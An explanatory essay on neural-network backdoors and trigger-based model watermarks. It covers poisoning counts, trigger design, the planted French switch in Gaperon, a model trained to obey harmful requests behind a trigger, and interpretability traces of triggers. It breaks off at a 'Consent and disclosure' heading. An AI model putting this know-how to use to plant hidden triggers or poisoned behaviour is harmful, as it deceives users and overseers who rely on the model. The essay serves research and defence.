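# Neural network backdoors and watermarks: their shared mechanism and the risk of hidden triggers

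## What backdoors and model watermarks are

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has planted without the knowledge of the people who rely on the network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern chosen by whoever planted the backdoor, it gives a response that the same person chose. A model watermark is a mark that the owner of a network puts into it so that they can later recognise it or a copy of it. Research on backdoors grew out of computer security and research on watermarks out of copyright protection, but many watermarks work like backdoors. The owner feeds the network a secret input and checks whether it gives the planted answer.

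### Training, fine-tuning and access

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To make one that reads handwritten digits, a developer gathers images, labels each with the correct digit, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the labels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this as a search for the weights that minimise the sum of L(F(x), z) over all training examples, where x is an input, z is its label, F(x) is the network's output, and L measures the distance between F(x) and z. A false label that somebody slipped in counts towards this sum in the same way as a true one. Language models learn in much the same way from running text, with the next token (a word or part of a word) as the label.

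Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, which shifts the model's existing weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) represents the change to a weight matrix as the matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before it. People fine-tune because training from scratch takes much more time and hardware. When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a good image network could take weeks on many graphics processors, while adapting an existing one took a few hours on a single processor. Many users therefore build on weights that someone else produced and inherit whatever else is in them.

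How much an outsider can learn about a finished model depends on their access to it. Someone with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Someone with white-box access can also read the weights, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The attack literature sometimes uses these terms differently. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses them to describe how much of the model and its training data an attacker can access.

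### Triggers and payloads

A language model might answer English questions in English but switch to French whenever a question contains three odd words. These words are the trigger, the input pattern or condition that activates a planted behaviour. The behaviour itself, here the switch to French, is the payload. If the people who rely on the model don't know about this arrangement, it is a backdoor.

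One such model family is Gaperon, a set of French and English language models. Its developers added 25,600 passages to the training text that switch from ordinary English to French after three Latin words. Planting a behaviour by adding chosen examples to the training data is called poisoning. The poisoning here was harmless, and *Gaperon* (2025) discloses it and offers the models to researchers as a test bed for detection. The trigger words made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens, and each passage appeared only once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the Latin words still switched the output to French in 91.2% of cases for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights), 98.9% for the middle one (8 billion) and 99.3% for the largest (24 billion).

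Much less poisoned data can be enough for a cruder payload. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents made all of them produce gibberish after a trigger, but that the attack failed with 100.

The Gaperon percentages are trigger success rates, meaning the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. Papers on attacks call this the attack success rate, and papers on watermarks call it watermark accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly, though the definition of "correctly" varies. In their own experiment with a switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues counted an untriggered output as correct if the language stayed the same. This measures whether the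 model switches languages without the trigger, but not the quality of the text.

An attacker needs both numbers to be high, since a model that has become visibly worse is likely to be inspected. Khilar describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before a question, the model nearly always agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, it gets about 88% of the questions right, the same as before the backdoor was added. Testing on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor, and guessing the phrase is hopeless because it is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

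Li and colleagues express this as a formula. If F is the model without the backdoor and G is the backdoored one, then G(x) = F(x) for every input without the trigger, and G(x) = R for every input with it, where R is the output the attacker chose. R can be a single wrong label for an image classifier, but in the French example it has to be a rule that translates F's answer into French. Real models satisfy each half of the formula only approximately, and the two rates measure how closely.

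Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, study a backdoor whose trigger makes a model switch to French. They give two reasons for using it as a test case for attacks. The switch is harmless and easy to measure, and it should share at least some machinery with a dangerous backdoor, because whatever the payload, a model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and redirect its output at the end. The second reason is a reasonable expectation more than a finding, because they traced only one trigger in one model.

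### Why owners mark their models

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) addresses the risk that customers who buy a trained network will share it beyond the terms of its licence. The network's weights are stored in files, which can also leak. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an anonymous user uploaded a large model under the name "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2024. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Users can also breach the licences of openly released models, which often carry conditions. Later in 2024, the team behind a model named Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that it was derived, without credit, from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

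Reuse is harder to detect when outsiders can reach a model only through an interface and cannot see its weights. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, released a model called Composer 2. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), an article on the spread of Chinese models abroad, reports that the launch post described the training at length but did not name the underlying model. Within a day a developer found an identifier in the service's logs that began with "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name prominently. Cursor was taking in roughly $167 million a month. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026) notes that Cursor's technical report does name Kimi K2.5 as the base. This does not prove a breach, since the companies could have agreed on separate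 terms. But the developer found the reuse through an identifier left in the logs, which a company determined to hide it would have changed before release.

An owner can check some watermarks by sending queries, without relying on that kind of slip. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) describe the standard case in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*. A thief copies a model, fine-tunes it a little and runs it as a paid service. The owner has a trigger set, which is a secret list of inputs with an assigned answer for each, and sends those inputs to the service. A marked model will give the assigned answers most of the time if the mark has survived the fine-tuning, while an unrelated model rarely will.

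A model watermark identifies a model, while an output watermark, which gets more public attention, identifies the text or images a model produces. An output watermark is a statistical pattern, such as a slight bias in word choice, that lets someone with only an essay test whether a given system wrote it. If the French-switching model had an output watermark, every long enough text it wrote would carry the mark. If the French switch itself were the watermark, the model's ordinary essays would carry no mark, and only someone who knew the three words could use the switch to identify the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, so some methods that train a mark into the weights still count as output watermarking because they aim to trace the text. They also note that many recent papers use "fingerprint" for what older ones called a model watermark. Fingerprinting used to mean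 recognising a model by traits it already had, without planting anything.

### From BadNets to watermarks

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. *BadNets*, published in August 2017, made the subject widely known. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, tests it on held-out examples, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer then needs weights that pass this test but misbehave on inputs with a trigger.

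They first tried it on handwritten digits, using poisoned examples and one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. For each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, the network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network, and it misread the triggered images as planned more than 99.9% of the time. They then tried American street signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker, the network mistook 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each type of sign separately would have noticed.

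The last experiment is the most relevant to people who download models. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of stickered ones. A Swedish network built the same way from a clean American network correctly classified 70.2% of the stickered signs, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. Amplifying the backdoor before handing over the American network could reduce accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

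A few months earlier, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues had published *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which they believed was the first attempt to watermark a deep network. Their method puts the mark in the weights. The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret matrix X of random numbers. Training then minimises E₀(w) + λE_R(w), where E₀ is the ordinary loss, λ sets the relative importance of the mark, and E_R is a penalty that shrinks as the product of X and one layer's weights w gets closer to encoding the chosen bits. To read the mark, the owner multiplies w by X again and counts each result of zero or more as a 1 and each negative result as a 0.

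With a 256-bit mark, the network misclassified 7.97% of a standard set of small photographs, a negligible difference from 8.04% without one. Every bit could still be read correctly after fine-tuning, and after the smallest 65% of the layer's weights were removed. When 80% were removed, two bits were wrong. Uchida and colleagues also wrote a second 256-bit mark into the same layer, as a rival might. This corrupted 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest layer they tested, but only 0.4% in the largest.

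Reading such a mark requires white-box access, so an owner can't use it to check a copy that is only available through an interface. In 2018, Adi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a backdoor as the watermark. The model gives secret wrong answers, which the owner can check with queries alone. More recently, *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of beneficial uses of backdoors, includes a language model that responds to a rare trigger with "Model by TeamX". *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements.

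In Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, Beat Buesser, a security researcher at IBM, described poisoning and watermarking as "two sides of the same technique". The difference is mainly what the user intends. Because the technique is dual-use, progress on watermarks may also help attackers. How worrying this is depends on why the two mechanisms coincide and whether anything besides intention separates them. It also depends on how detection fares as the condition that triggers the payload becomes narrower, and on which safeguards exist for the people who publish, share and use these models.

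## Why the same training step plants both

An attacker may want a network to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, while an owner may want the network to give a recognisable answer to a secret picture. Both want a network that does its normal job except on certain inputs. They can use the same procedure because training examples contain no record of why someone chose them.

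### An ordinary function with an exception

The formula that Li and colleagues give for a backdoor also fits a watermark. In a notation that covers both, the model M computes

M(x) = B(x) if x is in T

M(x) = f(x) otherwise

where f is the ordinary task, T is the set of inputs that carry the trigger, and B assigns a payload to each of them. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, define a watermarked network in this way and call B a "backdoor function". Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, define this type of watermark as a backdoor attack plus a check. The check passes if the model departs from the assigned answers on at most a fraction ε of the trigger inputs, where the owner sets ε.

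T can take different forms. The street-sign attack in *BadNets* put one sticker on many images. Li and colleagues write this as (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where x is the original image, p is the pattern, m is a mask with a 1 for every pixel the pattern overwrites, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. T then includes every possible image with the sticker on it. An owner's trigger set can instead be 100 particular pictures, each with its own answer. In principle, the condition for belonging to T can be anything a network can compute, even whether the input contains a valid digital signature.

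### One loss for two tasks

To get such a model, the trainer minimises a sum with two parts:

L(w) = Σ ℓ(M(x), y) over ordinary examples + λ Σ ℓ(M(x), B(x)) over triggered examples

The weights are w, and ℓ measures how far an output is from the desired one. Training on the ordinary examples keeps the network accurate and also teaches it to limit the exception to triggered inputs, because the first sum grows when the payload appears on untriggered ones. The network learns the exception from the triggered examples. The number λ sets how much an error on a triggered example counts relative to an error on an ordinary one. If λ is too small, the network may fail to learn the exception, and if it is too large, the network may learn the exception but perform worse on ordinary inputs.

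Li and colleagues describe an attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in which malicious code in a training library adds the second sum, and an algorithm balances the two parts automatically. Owners often set λ implicitly, by repeating the triggered examples. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones, a batch being the group of examples the network processes between weight updates. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, so each of their 100 trigger images appeared about ten times for every appearance of an ordinary image, which amounts to λ = 10. They also tried four and eight trigger images per batch, but two worked best.

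Someone who poisons training data doesn't need to change the loss, because the developer's own training adds up the errors on all the examples, including the poisoned ones. *DAWN* uses this to watermark copies made by thieves who send a model many queries and train a new model on the answers. The service deliberately answers fewer than 0.5% of queries wrongly. It picks them with a keyed hash, a function that always turns the same query into the same number, which nobody can predict without the key. A repeated query therefore always gets the same answer. A thief who trains on these answers unknowingly plants the owner's watermark in the stolen copy, just as a developer who trains on an attacker's poisoned data plants a backdoor.

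### Why the network stays accurate

Szyller and colleagues attribute both backdoors and watermarks to the "massive overcapacity" of neural networks. A large network has many weights that matter little to its main task, and it can fit even arbitrary labels. Adi and colleagues, who used this surplus capacity for watermarks, note that people had mostly regarded it as a security weakness because it makes backdoors possible.

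An exception also adds little to the model's total error because it covers so few inputs. Adi and colleagues show that if a model errs on a fraction ε of inputs outside the trigger set, its total error is at most ε + n/|D|, where n is the size of the trigger set and |D| is the number of possible inputs. There are so many possible images that 100 of them make no measurable difference. But this bound only counts the exception's effect on the trigger inputs themselves. Changing the weights for one input can change the outputs for others, so experiments are needed to check whether training confines the exception to the trigger set.

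### The watermark of Adi and colleagues

The owner starts with 100 abstract images and assigns each a class at random. One image in the paper got the label "automobile". Abstract images have no correct class and customers are unlikely to submit them, so the model's answers to them do no harm. Because the owner chooses the images and labels independently, anyone who learns some of the pairs learns nothing about the rest.

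Next, the owner makes a separate cryptographic commitment for each image and each label. Nobody else can read the committed contents, and the owner can't change them afterwards. The owner publishes the commitments and trains the network on ordinary and trigger images together, either from scratch or starting from a network that already works.

In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments in front of a judge. The judge checks that the contents match the published commitments and that the labels are wrong for the images, then sends the images to the suspect model. If the model gives the assigned label for all but a small fraction of them, the judge accepts the claim.

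Adi and colleagues tested the training on CIFAR-10, which sorts small photographs into 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which sorts them into 100.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No watermark | 93.42% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after ordinary training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | No watermark | 74.01% | 1.0% |
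| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after ordinary training | 73.62% | 100% |

The watermarked networks were slightly more accurate than the unmarked one on CIFAR-10 and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. The differences are all under 0.4 percentage points and go in both directions, so they look more like ordinary variation between training runs than a loss caused by the watermark. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.3 million training images, accuracy was 66.64% without the watermark and 66.51% with it, while accuracy on the trigger set rose from 0% to 100%.

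### What the commitment adds

Adi and colleagues also prove that any "strong" backdoor, combined with a commitment scheme, gives a watermark. A backdoor is strong if two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap and if the backdoor is hard to remove without knowing the trigger set. "Hard to remove" means that if a procedure could turn the marked model into an equally accurate unmarked one within a certain time, it could also produce an accurate model in that time from any starting point, even a useless network. A thief who could remove the backdoor would therefore gain nothing by stealing the model.

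The backdoor leaves the model as accurate as before and adds a mark that is hard to remove, but the mark alone isn't convincing evidence of ownership. Anyone with access to a model can feed it 100 random pictures, write down the answers and present them as a secret trigger set. The commitment prevents this by binding claimants to a list they fixed before they saw the model. Adi and colleagues call the resulting property non-trivial ownership. They also prove unforgeability, meaning that a rival who has only the published commitments can't open them and pose as the owner. Because the commitments reveal nothing about their contents, publishing them doesn't help anyone remove the mark.

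This depends on when the owner publishes the commitments. A list committed after the model's release could just record what the model already does. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the commitments on a public record with reliable dates, such as a blockchain.

The proof assumes that a strong backdoor exists, and Adi and colleagues don't prove that their training method produces one. Their evidence that it does comes from experiments in which the mark largely survived several kinds of fine-tuning, especially when they had trained it in from scratch. The judge also learns the trigger set, and if the judge leaks it, a thief can retrain the model on those images with other labels. To allow repeated public checks, Adi and colleagues sketch a method in which the owner commits to a longer list of trigger images and labels and reveals a randomly chosen part to show that the labels are wrong. The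 owner then uses the rest in a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the secret. The paper leaves an efficient version to later work.

### How unlikely a false match is

Suppose a model sorts images into 10 classes and the owner has 100 trigger images with random labels. An unmarked model has a one in ten chance of matching each label, so it should match about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of 3. The 7% that Adi and colleagues measured for their unmarked CIFAR-10 model is within this range. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of a high score:

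| Matches out of 100 | Chance for an unmarked model |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% |
| 20 or more | 0.2% |
| 30 or more | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 or more | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 90 or more | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |

A threshold of 20 would be too low, because a dishonest claimant could prepare 500 different lists, commit to all of them and expect about one to pass. At a threshold of 50, no feasible number of lists would help. So if a thief's fine-tuning removes half the mark, the owner still has overwhelming evidence.

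The calculation assumes that the owner drew the labels at random and that the suspect model had no connection with them. It doesn't assume that the unmarked model answers at random. A model that called every abstract image a frog would also match about 10 labels, because about 10 of the random labels would be "frog". If the owner had chosen labels that seemed to fit the pictures, other models might well agree with them, and the table would no longer apply.

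A trigger set can also be much smaller than 100. If the judge requires 90% agreement, 35 triggers are enough to keep the chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴ (about 5 × 10⁻²⁰). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that an average strays far from its expected value.

### Secret questions for language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, but an owner can fingerprint one by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines the fingerprint as a trigger prompt x paired with a target completion y. The owner sends x to a suspect model and checks whether the reply begins with y.

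In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues plant thousands of these pairs in one model and trace the idea back to *BadNets* and to Adi and colleagues. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) cites one of their examples, in which the question asks for the official language of Germany and the planted answer is "Deutsch".

Nasery and colleagues train the model to minimise the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the secret pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x. This is the triggered half of the joint loss. In place of the ordinary half, they use two safeguards. They mix in text that the original model generated, so that training also rewards its earlier behaviour. After every update, they average the new weights with the original ones, which has the same effect as penalising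 the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

Nasery and colleagues use secret prompts that look like ordinary English, since a thief could easily filter out strings of random characters. To choose the reply to each prompt, they rank the possible next tokens by the probability the original model gives them. They skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random among the next three. The resulting replies make sense but are uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% under the original model.

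This choice greatly affected how much the model's performance dropped. With 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, entirely random replies to English prompts reduced its score on a set of general benchmarks to 43.5 without the safeguards and 55.8 with them. With the uncommon but sensible replies, the scores were 58.0 and 61.1, respectively. Random replies did much less harm when the prompts were also random tokens, presumably because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

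With English prompts and random replies, performance dropped markedly beyond 256 fingerprints. With the better replies, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 without a significant drop. This suggests that the practical limit comes less from running out of room in the weights than from changing how the model behaves on similar inputs.

With only three candidate replies, an unrelated model is more likely to match a fingerprint by chance than in the image example, with a probability as high as 1/3. Nasery and colleagues bound the chance that such a model matches more than m out of M fingerprints by exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²), where k is the number of candidate replies. After they fine-tuned the fingerprinted model on other data, 77% of its 1,024 fingerprints (about 788) still worked. By the bound with k = 3, the chance that an unrelated model would match that many is below 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

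### How few examples are enough

Owners and attackers both need few examples. Adi and colleagues used 100 images to watermark a model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* compares its method with an earlier fingerprinting method that uses eight secret prompts, all leading to the same reply. Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition, where five poisoned images among 600,000 were enough when the trigger was one particular input. The attack took 50 when the trigger was a pattern that had to work on many faces, such as a pair of glasses.

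Souly and colleagues show that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models of four sizes, each size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models were also trained on more ordinary text, as is usual in practice. The 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well at all four sizes, whereas it should have been much weaker in the largest model if the share had been decisive.

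The same pattern appeared with other payloads. Souly and colleagues further trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% were similarly effective once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the ordinary fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

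The joint loss may explain this. Adding ordinary text makes the triggered part a smaller share of the total, but ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the network unlearn the exception. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution. However, the language-switch backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

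The counts for owners and attackers are not directly comparable. Adi and colleagues' 100 images were 100 separate facts, and the network was trained on each one hundreds of times. The 250 documents taught a single rule, which then had to work in new contexts. Such a rule also seems to need a minimum number of examples, since the attack failed with 100 documents. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Apertus, another open model family. Its developers had included 50 trigger conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to produce replies in German. In early tests the released models did not respond reliably, probably because there were so few examples.

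It is still uncertain how far these results apply to real attacks. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their payloads were also simple, and a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful series of actions by an AI agent, may need more examples.

### From trigger to output inside Gaperon

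Three studies from 2026 examine the internals of the Gaperon models, which have a German trigger as well as the French one. These models process text in a series of layers and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position.

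Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model using activation patching. They recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt with the trigger, then ran the same prompt with the trigger disrupted. They copied the recorded activity of one component at a time into the disrupted run to measure how much of the switch to French each component restored.

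Kulumba and colleagues found that the model assembles the trigger early, mainly between layers 3 and 7. The effect is spread across many attention heads, none of which accounts for more than about 3% of it. The heads appear to combine the nine tokens into three words and then gather the words at the last position. The trigger depends heavily on the order of tokens within each word but very little on the order of the words. It worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and in 69.8% of cases with the words fully reversed. When they shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts made the model favour French.

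The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that is hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the residual stream whether a text was French or English. In many of these layers, the classifiers labelled the triggered prompts as English. Yet overwriting the last position at any single layer almost eliminated the switch to French, which shows that the signal was already there. They describe the signal as running at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. This description is less certain than the overwriting result, because they also found that the middle layers have no stable direction for French to compare it with. In the last layer, the feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

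Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses parts of the network that already handle language. For each of the three model sizes, they identified the ten attention heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for continuing text already in French or German. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, while chance would predict almost none. In the 8-billion-weight model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues put more emphasis on the feed-forward block in the last layer, but they measured the effect differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Both indicate that the trigger uses the parts of the model that normally produce French. Lasnier and colleagues also found that models of every size recognize the trigger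 early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers.

Finding a part of the network that responds to the trigger is easier than finding one that controls the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, each active on few inputs. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, they found features in the attention heads, the feed-forward block and the residual stream that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But removing features from the attention heads or the feed-forward block had little effect on the output, while removing selected features from the residual stream cut the share of French replies from 82% to 3%. In the same layer, adding a feature to the network's activity on prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

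Removing features reduced German replies from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature to ordinary prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model's command of it was weak.

If a trigger mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, training only needs to create the link between them. This would help explain why a few hundred documents can be enough. It would also fit the fingerprinting results, where sensible but uncommon replies did less damage than random ones and survived fine-tuning far more often (77% against 9% with the safeguards in place). The connection between these findings is still a hypothesis, because the Gaperon studies traced only language switches in one family of models. A network may store a list of secret questions and answers more like the way it stores facts.

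## What separates a watermark from a backdoor

Since owners and attackers can use the same training step, it is tempting to conclude that they make the same thing. The argument has four premises:

1. A trigger-based watermark has a secret trigger.
2. It has a planted payload.
3. Ordinary tests do not reveal it.
4. Nothing else in the mechanism matters.

If all four are true, a trigger-based watermark simply is a backdoor, and "watermark" is a kinder word for it.

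Many researchers already describe ownership marks as backdoors. Nasery and colleagues treat the presence of a backdoor as the signature that distinguishes an owner's model from others. *EverTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen language models, describes backdoor-based fingerprinting as an adaptation of poisoning attacks and labels the owner's training examples "poison". *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a backdoored image classifier by a function that adds the trigger and the target label that the classifier outputs in response. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it would also cover a classifier that its owner had marked in this way.

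### Testing the premises

Watermark owners aim for secrecy but don't always achieve it. *ImF* (2025) tested published language models with an earlier kind of fingerprint, whose secret prompt was a jumble of characters from several scripts. Arbitrary strings containing just two Japanese characters sometimes triggered the fingerprint reply. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad and Lukas, 2019) describes an attack that detects whether a model contains a watermark. Attackers who plant backdoors have the same problem. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and searched for the triggers by trying tokens one at a time. They found many tokens that also made the models comply with harmful requests, though nobody had planted them. Imperfect secrecy therefore doesn't distinguish a watermark from a backdoor.

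The second premise, that someone planted the trigger, is true of any trigger-based watermark, but it concerns the model's history, and an inspector who finds a trigger may be unable to tell whether anyone put it there. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small image patches that act like planted triggers in networks trained on clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

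Whether the third premise holds depends on the test. The fingerprinted models in *ImF* also gave the secret reply to about 3% of ordinary questions, so a tester who asked 100 of them would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models given clean fine-tuning. Average scores on three standard benchmarks hardly differed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Owners and attackers both have reason to suppress such side effects, but they don't always succeed.

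The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which *ImF* disputes. According to that paper, fingerprints differ from backdoors in intent, trigger patterns and activation conditions, since a good fingerprint uses natural, coherent text. But intent isn't part of the mechanism, and there are counterexamples to the other two differences. One of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted fires when a request is in Gen Z slang, which is fairly natural text, while the fingerprint that misfired used gibberish.

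Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, provide better evidence for the premise. They connect an image classifier in parallel with a circuit that checks digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The circuit looks for a signed message that comes with the image, for instance in the lowest bits of its pixels, and changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. The attack and the watermark both produce a wrong label. For the watermark, the owner gives an auditor some signed messages to check that this happens. The same kind of circuit can restrict a model to authorised users, or help an owner work out which customer leaked it.

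Still, the argument leaves out a feature of the mechanism that matters, namely which inputs the trigger can affect. The sticker in *BadNets* works on any stop sign, so anyone who has it can make the network misread signs that other people depend on. The watermark of Adi and colleagues responds to 100 abstract pictures, so a thief who stole the list could do little more than make the network call an abstract picture an automobile. Both have a secret trigger and a planted payload that ordinary tests miss, but only the sticker lets its holder change how the network reads inputs that matter. This difference doesn't separate watermarks from backdoors in general, because some owners also use a pattern stamped on ordinary images as a watermark, but it does make the fourth premise too strong.

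### Intent

The argument also assumes that a mechanism is enough to make something a backdoor. Definitions in general computer security differ on this. *Backdoor*, a glossary entry from the digital rights group EFF, describes a way into a system that users generally can't see and that can have legitimate purposes. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that some definitions cover only attackers' tools, while others include an administrator's maintenance access. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon require that the implementer add the construct intentionally, that the end-user not know about it, and that it compromise the security the user expects.

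A neural network's weights don't record its developer's intent, which is probably the first thing most people would use to tell a watermark from a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon compare the system as its developer designed it, as it really is, and as the user expects it to be. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. An analyst can reconstruct the real system by taking the product apart, but needs other evidence of the developer's design, such as source code change logs. For a neural network, the nearest equivalents are the training data and code, which a buyer often never sees.

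A model's weights may reveal little about why it behaves as it does. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports testing DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, but 27.2% of the time when its instructions added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This behavior looks like a weak backdoor with a political trigger. CrowdStrike ran the model from its weights, without the filters of DeepSeek's online service, and still could not establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code.

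### Harm

An inspector who has the trigger can run the model on it and see what the payload does, but one who has only the model must first search for a trigger. Even with the trigger, the inspector needs a standard for judging harm, and researchers who mark datasets disagree about what that standard should be.

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) calls a watermark ζ-harmless if BA(f) − BA(f̂) < ζ, where BA is clean accuracy, f is a model trained on the original data, f̂ is a model trained on the marked data, and ζ is the largest loss the owner will tolerate. This definition doesn't consider triggered inputs, so the backdoored digit networks in *BadNets*, which lost almost no clean accuracy, would also be harmless for all but the strictest ζ. *Domain Watermark* (2023) rejects this standard and argues that backdoor watermarks are harmful in principle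 because they work by making a model misclassify easy inputs.

The stricter standard is closer to what users care about, but it leaves out how much harm a wrong answer does. That depends on where the model is used, which the person who planted the mark may not know. A false label that is a nuisance in a photo album can be dangerous in a car. How much control the trigger gives also matters. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) warns that marks with a fixed wrong answer create serious new risks, and proposes marks whose wrong answers are unpredictable. The paper acknowledges that attackers could also use this method, but expects them to gain less from it.

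### Consent and disclosure

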